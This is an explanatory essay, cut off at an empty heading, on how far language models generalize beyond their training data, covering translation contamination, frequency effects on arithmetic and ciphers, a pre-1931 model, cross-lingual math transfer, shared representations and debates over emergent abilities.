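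Some of the pairs looked like the prompts used to test translation. A common prompt puts the name of each language and a colon before the text, as in "French:", and the researchers found this format well over a thousand times in the data. They also found labels in the language itself, such as "Français:". When they translated out of English with these native labels and no examples in the prompt, PaLM wrote in the requested language 97 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the English labels. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. PaLM's zero-shot score therefore depended partly on whether the prompt resembled something in its training data.

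Finding translations in the data doesn't prove that PaLM learned to translate from them. To test this, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the pairs. They scored the translations into English with BLEU, the scale used above for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is calculated as follows:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the machine's translation that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the human one, and otherwise equals 1. Suppose the human translation is "she bought fresh bread at the market" and the machine writes "she bought fresh bread in the market". Six of its seven words match, as do four of its six two-word sequences, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The score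 is 49, although only one word differs. Good translations can therefore score far below 100, and differences between models on the same test mean more than the scores themselves. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score.

The smaller models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one version of the training data, the researchers replaced the pieces that contained translation pairs, about 0.5 percent of the total, with other bilingual text. These are the average scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

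| Model | Examples in prompt | All data | Translation pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | none | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | none | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The small model lost 7.4 points, more than half its score, when it had no translation pairs in training and no examples in the prompt. The larger model lost only 1.8 points under the same conditions. Nobody has repeated this experiment with a model the size of PaLM, so we don't know how much PaLM relied on its 30 million pairs. If the loss keeps shrinking as models get larger, the pairs may have made very little difference to PaLM.

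This trend may mean that larger models can work out how to translate from separate texts in each language, or that they learn more from the translations that the search tools miss. In a more drastic version of the experiment, Briakou and colleagues removed everything that their tools identified as non-English, and the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 17.3 without examples in the prompt. It could do this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. They suggest that it used foreign text that the filter had missed, or similarities between languages that share a script.

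Foreign text often survives such filters, as it did in GPT-2's training data. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022), Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language detector over six widely used collections of "English" text. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. Even in the worst cases, this was less than 1 percent of the collection, which is within the error rate of a good language detector. One of the collections, C4, still contained foreign text after its makers had used such a detector to remove it.

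Researchers had reported that models trained on these collections did surprisingly well in languages supposedly absent from their training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested several of these models on labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in about 50 languages. For the larger version of a model called RoBERTa, accuracy in a language had a correlation of 0.67 with the amount of that language in the training data, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor of accuracy. For another model, T5, the correlation with the amount of data was only 0.13, possibly because its vocabulary lacked many foreign characters and placeholders took their place. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not train a model on purely English text for comparison, and they doubt that anyone could assemble enough of it.

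Contamination usually means that a test's questions appear in the training data. Researchers can check for this by searching the data for matching strings of text, as Brown and colleagues did for the arithmetic problems they gave GPT-3. The examples above are contamination in a looser sense, because the data contain the task but not the test. This kind is much harder to rule out, since people can demonstrate translation in too many ways for any list of strings to cover.

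### Models do better on what their data contain more often

Another way to find out how much a model depends on its training data is to compare how well it does on common and rare versions of the same task. Someone who knows how to multiply can multiply by 23 as well as by 24, however often each number comes up in print. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested whether this was true of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They chose it because its training data are public, so they could count how often each number appears.

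They asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by each number from 1 to 50, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on questions about 24 differed from its accuracy on questions about 23 by more than 20 percentage points. Razeghi and colleagues then ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared the most common tenth with the least common tenth:

gap = accuracy on the most common 10% − accuracy on the least common 10%

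With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36 percent of multiplication problems correctly overall, and its accuracy was 78 points higher for common numbers than for rare ones. For addition, it answered 88 percent correctly and the gap was 17 points. These gaps are especially striking because even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the training data. For converting decades into years, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples. That task only requires adding a zero to the end of a number, which GPT-J had apparently learned to do for rare numbers as well as common ones.

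Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the differences. Some numbers, such as 10 and 50, are common and easy to multiply by, which would produce part of the gap even in a model with a sound general method. But their results weaken the argument from GPT-3's overlap check. Even if a particular sum never appeared in the training data, a model may do better on it because its numbers appeared there often.

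An experiment can separate a task's frequency from its difficulty by controlling what goes into the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More*, published in May 2026, reports such an experiment on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The experimenters invented tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain and inserted examples into the pretraining data at chosen frequencies. One of the tasks was modular addition, where totals start again from zero after a certain number, like the hours on a clock. Larger models learned tasks that were rare in the data, while smaller models learned them only when they were more frequent.

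This makes claims about absent tasks harder to defend as models grow. A large model may learn a task from a few examples that researchers might easily overlook and that a small model would never have learned from. This would also explain why the larger of Briakou and colleagues' models could still translate after the researchers had removed most of the translations from the training data.

Ciphers let researchers compare tasks that are equally difficult but not equally common. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the decoding method is the same whatever the number. But people online mostly use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, estimated that rot-13 is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2, and more than 100 times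 as common as a shift of 12. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was much better at decoding rot-13 than a shift of 2. It also correctly decoded every word of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

This wrong answer is a fluent English sentence, and McCoy and colleagues had predicted errors of this type. They start from Bayes' rule, which says how to weigh possible answers given the coded text:

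P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text, regardless of the code. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit, so the second factor wouldn't matter. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers could fit, and it will tend to produce the one that sounds most natural. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models trained to predict text should behave roughly as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

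To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues used rot-13 to encode ordinary sentences from news articles and scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 percent of the scrambled ones. When it reversed lists of words, its accuracy fell from 97 to 53 percent if the correct answer was an unlikely sequence. It scored 42 percent on standard Pig Latin, a word game in which players move the start of each word to its end, and 23 percent on a rare variant. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts, and they point out that more elaborate ones can raise the scores a good deal. They claim that rare tasks are harder for a language model than common ones, not that it can't do them.

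A year later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the original versions, o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. But its scores on several tasks were nearly perfect, which left little room for a difference to appear, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was noticeably better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding unusual messages with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

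The number of tokens o1 used was another measure of difficulty. It was always right when it made an acronym from the first letters of a list of words, and right 99.9 percent of the time when it used the second letters, but the second-letter version took far more tokens. So o1 had largely overcome the disadvantage of rare tasks, partly by working longer. Its accuracy still depended on how natural the answer was. It decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable. These tests are now two years old, and more recent reasoning models may do better.

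Two other studies of ciphers suggest what the models were doing. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, was usually less accurate on the second and third letters of a message than on the first. The exception was English text with a shift of 3, the cipher named after Julius Caesar, which suggests that the model had memorized how common words look in that code. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better instructions for a task. It helped most with the less common shifts, probably because the new instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. These models could evidently follow a general procedure when the instructions spelled it out, but they did not reliably use it on their own.

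### Training a model on text from before 1931

Researchers can't search web data for every possible demonstration of a task, but they can choose training text that is too old to contain one. This is one of the ideas behind talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, April 2026). The training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It should contain no computer code, because digital computers did not exist yet.

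Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn to write programs in Python, a language that appeared some sixty years later. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and they counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. This is a generous standard. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

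1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent. A score on this test therefore shows whether a model can ever produce a correct program, but gives little evidence of whether it can do so reliably.

For comparison, the researchers trained a series of models with matching designs on modern web pages, which include plenty of code. The models trained on old text did far worse, although their performance improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to examples in the prompt.

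The most interesting of these programs decodes a cipher. The vintage model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and had to write a function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which is correct. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. The evidence for that is thin, since a model that copies examples with small random changes would also sometimes produce the answer, and this one had 100 attempts. Even if the model did understand inverse functions, it need not have discovered the idea for itself, because people had been writing about ciphers, and about undoing addition by subtraction, for centuries before 1931. Only the notation was certainly new to the model, and the prompt contained examples of it.

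The missing code is not the only reason for the model's poor results. Old books exist only on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They also compared talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web pages with the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse on standard tests of knowledge, but about half of the gap disappeared when they left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

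Some text from after the cutoff got into the training data, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out text that looked too recent, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaked text of this kind would not help a model program in Python, but a misdated computer manual would. The models' weak results suggest that little code got through. The chat version of talkie is less suitable for such tests, because Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge its answers and to produce conversations for its training.

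Another measurement supports the view that most of the later text was kept out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie scored 1.14 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on text from after it. Like the loss, this measure is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A large leak would probably have made the difference between the two scores smaller.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. *Chronologic*, a September 2026 study of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. A larger version would be a useful test, because the Python scores were rising with model size and nobody knows how high they will go.

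### Can a model work out what zero is?

A narrower task is easier to keep out of the data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model that had learned arithmetic without zero could handle problems that involve zero. They trained models on 10,000 problems that add and subtract two to four single digits, such as "4+9-8+8=13". They held out every problem in which zero was the answer or one of the numbers being added or subtracted. The symbol still appeared in training at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, which gave the models some evidence of its place among the digits.

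Their main model had 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Before training it on arithmetic, they pretrained it on English text from a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They removed every document that contained mathematical symbols, which left 45 percent of the documents, and turned most numerals into words. To check the filter, they measured how well the model predicted arithmetic problems before it had trained on any. It did far worse than a model pretrained on unfiltered text, as expected if the filter had removed the arithmetic.

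None of the models learned to handle zero. They became accurate on new problems without it, but their scores on problems with it never improved during training. The model pretrained on unfiltered text, which presumably mentioned zero many times, also failed, as did two public models with about 1 billion parameters. Those two could already do ordinary arithmetic, so the experimenters replaced all the digits with new symbols, and the models failed to connect one of these symbols with zero. The failures therefore reflect both an inability to invent the concept of zero and trouble connecting an unfamiliar symbol to a familiar concept.

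Adding a small number of problems containing zero changed the result. When Zeng and colleagues added 64 of them to the 10,000, the model pretrained on filtered English got more than 60 percent of the zero problems right. With 1,024 it got more than 90 percent right. A model not pretrained on English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well, so pretraining on ordinary prose had made arithmetic easier to learn, even though the prose contained no sums.

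Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The model did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. When they repeated the experiment in base 8, where the highest digit is 7, the model did worst on 0 and 7. One explanation is that a model can fill a gap between digits it was trained on but can't extend the pattern beyond them. The vectors that represent digits inside the model fit this explanation, because the vector for a missing middle digit resembled more of the other digits' vectors than the vector for a missing 0 or 9 did. If this is right, zero was hard mainly because it is at the end of the range, and the idea of nothing had little to do with it.

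These models are much smaller than PaLM or the models of 2026, and they had to answer without writing out any steps. A larger model that reasons before it answers might infer what the 0 must mean from the fact that 10 comes after 9. But the largest models were all trained on text about zero, so testing this would require either training one from scratch on text with zero filtered out or finding a concept that nobody has written about.

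## Can a model use in French what it learned in English?

Boaz Barak describes a model that learns to solve mathematics problems in English and also sees some French literature, but no mathematics problems in French. He told MIT Technology Review that the model can "from that generalize to solving math problems in French", and he called this "something beyond what statistics can tell you about". He was less impressed that a model trained on English problems can solve new English problems.

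To test the example directly, researchers would have to pretrain a model on English text that includes mathematics and French text that does not, then give it mathematics problems in French. The closest experiments either start from a model that could already do mathematics in French, or include all kinds of French text in the training data and test something other than mathematics.

### Practising on English problems

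In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much training in English improves a model's mathematics in ten other languages. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 English problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training made higher-scoring solutions more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. A correct final answer earned 80 percent of the score, and using the right format and language earned the rest. They tested the model on 500 problems that GPT-4o had translated from English, and told the model to answer in the language of the question.

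Accuracy in English rose from 74.8 to 79.2 percent. In French it rose from 62.6 to 68.2 percent, so the model solved 28 more French problems even though it had practiced only in English. The gains varied by language, from 6.2 points in Japanese to 1.0 in Spanish and 0.8 in Telugu. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because the model answered each question only once and one point equals only five problems.

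To compare languages, Yang and colleagues used a transferability index:

relative gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

index = relative gain in the other language / relative gain in the training language

If a model's score rises from 50 to 60 percent in English (a relative gain of 20 percent) and from 40 to 44 percent in French (a relative gain of 10 percent), the index for French is 10/20, or 0.5. An index of 1 would mean that both languages had the same relative gain. When there are several tests, the index is the average of their ratios.

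In the experiment, accuracy rose by 8.9 percent in French and 5.9 percent in English, relative to their starting scores, which gives French an index of about 1.5. The index averaged 1.16 over the ten languages, which means their relative gains were larger than English's on average. In percentage points, however, English gained 4.4 and the other languages gained only 3.2 on average. The two measures differ because the same gain in points produces a higher index for a language that starts with a lower score. Swahili has an index of 1.3, though its accuracy only rose from 18.0 to 19.4 percent. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use the index only alongside plain accuracy.

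Transfer also depended on the model and the kind of training. After the same training in English, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Tibetan rose from 0.8 to 15.0 percent, while Qwen's rose from 10.4 to 13.6 percent. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the 1,000 problems instead of using reinforcement learning, its accuracy still improved in English, but its average across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fell from 27.4 to 22.1 percent.

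Adding Russian versions of the same 1,000 practice problems raised the model's average accuracy across all eleven languages from 54.24 to 57.87 percent. In the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which have relatively little text available for training), it rose from 29.53 to 36.27 percent. Part of the improvement came from having twice as many problems to practise on. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 English problems instead, its average accuracy was 55.82 percent, about 2 points lower than with the mixture of English and Russian. In French, adding the Russian problems lowered accuracy from 68.2 to 67.2 percent.

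These results show that practice in one language can improve mathematics in another. But Qwen already solved 62.6 percent of the French problems before the experiment, so they don't show that a model can learn to do mathematics in French from English practice alone. Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included French pages about mathematics. The English practice may mostly have taught it to make better use of skills it already had, such as setting out a solution and giving the answer in the expected format. Llama's improvement in Tibetan is hard to explain any other way, since 1,000 English problems can't have taught it any Tibetan.

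It also matters what counts as solving a problem "in French", because a model can understand a French question and then reason about it in English. When Yang and colleagues stopped telling the model trained on English problems which language to use, it replied in a different language from the question 76 percent of the time, presumably English in most cases. Its average accuracy rose from 54.2 to 57.8 percent.

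*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives evidence that reasoning in English and reasoning in other languages are separate skills. It compares a Qwen model with a version that Alibaba had pretrained further on more than a trillion tokens of English and Chinese mathematics. The extra training slightly improved results in most languages when the model reasoned in English, but made results worse when it reasoned in the language of the question. Results in Chinese fell by 36.4 percent, even though the extra training had included Chinese.

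### Pretraining without mixed-language documents

Researchers who pretrain a model from scratch can control what it sees. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English web text and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. They trained further models after removing the documents that contained both languages, which made up 2.4 percent of the English and French data. Then they put back either the translations or the documents that mixed the languages in other meaningful ways, such as forum discussions. These are the BLEU scores for French:

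| Training data | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| Mixed-language documents removed | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Only translations put back | 22.7 | 28.8 |
| Only other mixtures put back | 17.4 | 18.7 |

Translations were only about 15 percent of the removed documents, but putting them back restored most of the lost performance. They came from sources such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionaries and Airbnb listings. In the audit of PaLM's data, the smaller model also lost about half its score without such text, while the larger one lost much less. Shao and colleagues did not train a larger model, so the losses they found may also be smaller in larger models.

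The models trained without mixed-language documents often failed to switch languages. When asked to translate into German, one model wrote German only 44 percent of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. Its German translations kept the gist but lost detail. For example, it translated "kids" as "Familie" (family).

Scores on reasoning and comprehension changed much less than translation scores. On a multiple-choice test of picking the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy in French was 38.0 percent with the mixed-language documents and 38.5 percent without them. Shao and colleagues conclude that understanding and reasoning across languages seem possible without bilingual text.

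This evidence is weaker than it looks when it comes to reasoning. The models had trained on 60 billion tokens of French, so they could have learned whatever the French tests required from French alone. They also did poorly on some of the tests even when trained with the mixed-language documents, so their scores had little room to fall without them. On French science questions, where guessing among four answers gives about 25 percent, accuracy was 29.1 percent with the documents and 26.4 percent without. None of the tests was in mathematics.

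Questions about a document in another language are a better test of transfer. Shao and colleagues reported two such tests for German and Spanish. When the models had to answer in the language of the question, removing the mixed-language documents lowered the share of exact answers from 30.4 to 27.5 percent. When the answer was in the language of the document, the share rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.2 percent. The models could therefore connect two languages that had almost never appeared together in their training documents. The exceptions were documents that the filter kept because they had only a trace of a second language, such as an English page that was 1 percent French.

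The models' internal vectors suggest how they made the connection. Shao and colleagues took 3,000 sentences with their translations and checked how often a sentence's vector was closer to its own translation's than to any other. In a middle layer, this was true 93.7 percent of the time when the training data included all documents and 92.5 percent when it excluded mixed-language ones. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent. Models trained on almost entirely separate texts had still learned to match whole sentences by meaning, but were less able to match individual words.

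### Representations shared between languages

The usual explanation for transfer is that a model converts text in any language into a shared internal form, works on that, and turns the result back into words. If the steps for solving an equation operate on the shared form, a model could learn them from English text and apply them to a French problem.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a form in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable approximation of parts of the network out of "features", which often correspond to a recognizable concept. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite, and most of them were active in all three languages. Separate features represented the prompt's language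 and made the model answer in it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the features active in every language affect the answer by changing them in the original model as it processed each prompt. When they turned down the "opposite" features and turned up "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", also taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

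These interventions are good evidence that the model used the same machinery in all three languages, at least for this prompt. But the synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal. The published examples are also successes, and the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the shared features for "large" favoured the English word by default, which gave English a special role.

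To see whether languages commonly share features, the researchers compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported preliminary follow-up work in which the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more of the text.

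Some researchers have also intervened on mathematical reasoning, which is much harder than finding an opposite. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) identified features that were active when a model reasoned successfully in a language with plenty of training text, such as English or Spanish. The experimenters then pushed the model's internal activity toward those features while it worked in a language with little training text. This closed 25 to 33 percent of the performance gap without any further training. The model evidently already had some reasoning ability that it did not fully use in the weaker language. Most of the gap remained, so failure to use shared features may be only part of the problem.

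Models also differ in how many features they share across languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes swapping the values of shared features between languages during mathematical reasoning to see how much the model's predictions change. The five models in the study fell into distinct groups by how many of their features were shared across languages, so a result from Claude or Qwen may not hold for another model.

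In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) investigated why some models develop shared representations across languages and others don't. They trained very small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. The facts came in two artificial languages, which used different words for everything except names, places and years. The models recalled more than 99 percent of the facts in the language they had seen them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Transfer was good only when a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. Some transfer occurred even when no fact appeared in both languages in training.

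Two properties of the data kept the representations separate. The language gave a clue to the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often, and the languages were easy to tell apart, as when each has its own script. Blum and colleagues changed the data to test both. Transfer improved when they added new facts so that each city and year appeared equally often in both languages. Transfer was worse when they wrote one language in capitals and the other in lower case than when they wrote both in lower case.

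If the same is true of mathematics, English and French are a favourable pair for transfer. Knowing which language an equation appears in does not help to predict its solution, and the two languages share numerals and most of an alphabet. But Blum and colleagues tested only the recall of single facts, and they caution that multi-step reasoning may work differently.

### How much of Barak's example stands

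The evidence supports Barak's claim that mathematical skill can pass from English to French, but not the idea that French literature is enough. The models that do well in French were trained on a great deal of other French text, probably including lessons and solved problems. Novels would also leave gaps in a model's vocabulary. The French for "prime number" is "nombre premier", which looks as if it means "first number", and a model might be trained on many novels without learning what it means. Shao and colleagues' models matched single words only weakly, which suggests that such terms would be an obstacle, though a larger model might work some of them out from context.

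Barak's remark about statistics is harder to judge. If the training data included French mathematics, solving new French problems is partly ordinary generalization, and English practice only adds to it. If the data included none, shared representations would explain how a model could still solve them. We would still need to explain why training on separate texts produces those representations. So far, Blum and colleagues have only shown what encourages them in very small models.

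## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Small language models fail completely at some tasks that large ones do well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Researchers could not have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. This stood out because a model's loss falls so regularly with size that developers can forecast it from small experiments.

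Wei and colleagues collected published results from five families of models (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) and plotted scores on eight tasks against the amount of computation used in training. Scores stayed near chance over a wide range of computation, then rose well above it. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it, and scores began to rise at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, began to rise at 68 billion.

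Another test, Word in Context, measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested, but only in its largest version, with 540 billion parameters.

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM may have had better training data.

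Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from why it appears at all. GPT-3 set a record on a trivia test, beating systems trained for it, but scores had risen smoothly with model size. By Wei and colleagues' definition, this ability was not emergent, even though nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to answer trivia questions.

### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is L tokens long, and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then

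P(whole answer right) = p × p × … × p = p^L

Since the loss on a token is −log p, p rises smoothly when the loss falls smoothly. The score for exact answers behaves differently, as an answer of five tokens shows:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
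| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of exact answers grows about tenfold, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Small tests sharpen this contrast. With a p of 0.2, a model would get one problem in 3,125 exactly right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 problems.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show how much the scoring method can matter. The versions with roughly 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got about 1, 8 and 80 percent of the answers right. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, those scores correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. The last increase is the largest partly because there was no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters. This calculation is only a rough guide, since GPT-3's tokens don't match digits and its errors are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues also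 assume independence as an approximation, and acknowledge that the assumption is false.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores even when the answer is a single letter. The usual method gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. With two options, if the probability of the correct one rises from 49 to 51 percent, the score goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24, where lower is better.

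Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, performance on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or changed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

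Schaeffer and colleagues could not run most of the other models, so they used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Wei's list of emergent abilities involved only four of BIG-Bench's 39 main scoring methods, and more than 92 percent of the abilities appeared under either exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. These are natural ways to score a test, so that percentage alone doesn't prove that they caused the jumps. A better test is to change only the scoring method. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared.

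Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In networks that compress and then reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Other networks gradually became more accurate at classifying single handwritten characters. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a group right, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

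### What the argument leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that researchers had created some of the reported emergent abilities by their choice of score, not that language models can't have such abilities. For many purposes, a score that counts only fully correct answers is the right one. A bank can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Predicting when models will be able to do such work requires predicting when they will get the whole answer right, even if the number of errors falls smoothly.

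A smooth curve drawn after the results are known does not show that anyone could have predicted them. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks, and found that it improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that they could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise. The formula p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, can help with a forecast when L is known and p follows a known curve. It is less useful for long reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer in many ways.

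Some jumps also remain when researchers use a different scoring method. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer on two multiple-choice tests, and performance still stayed flat before it began to improve. One test was MMLU, which has four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, from history to law.

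### A threshold in loss instead of size

Small models trained on a lot of good text sometimes beat much larger ones, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed using the pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

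On eight of the tasks, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. It then climbed gradually, so only the start of the improvement was abrupt. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tasks were harder than the rest, but they did not test this explanation.

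To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues also scored the exam questions by the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score was harder to interpret, because it began to improve while accuracy was still at chance. Du and colleagues note that this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything about the task. For a question with four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all four. A model that assigns 100 percent probability to a random option has an average score of 1.5, while one that assigns 25 percent to each option scores 0.75. The second model's score is better because lower scores mean less error, but neither model has learned any of the answers.

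Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one. This explains why a small, well-trained model can have an ability that a larger one lacks, but it does not predict the threshold for a new task. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so developers can't apply it directly to another family of models.

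### Two groups of training runs

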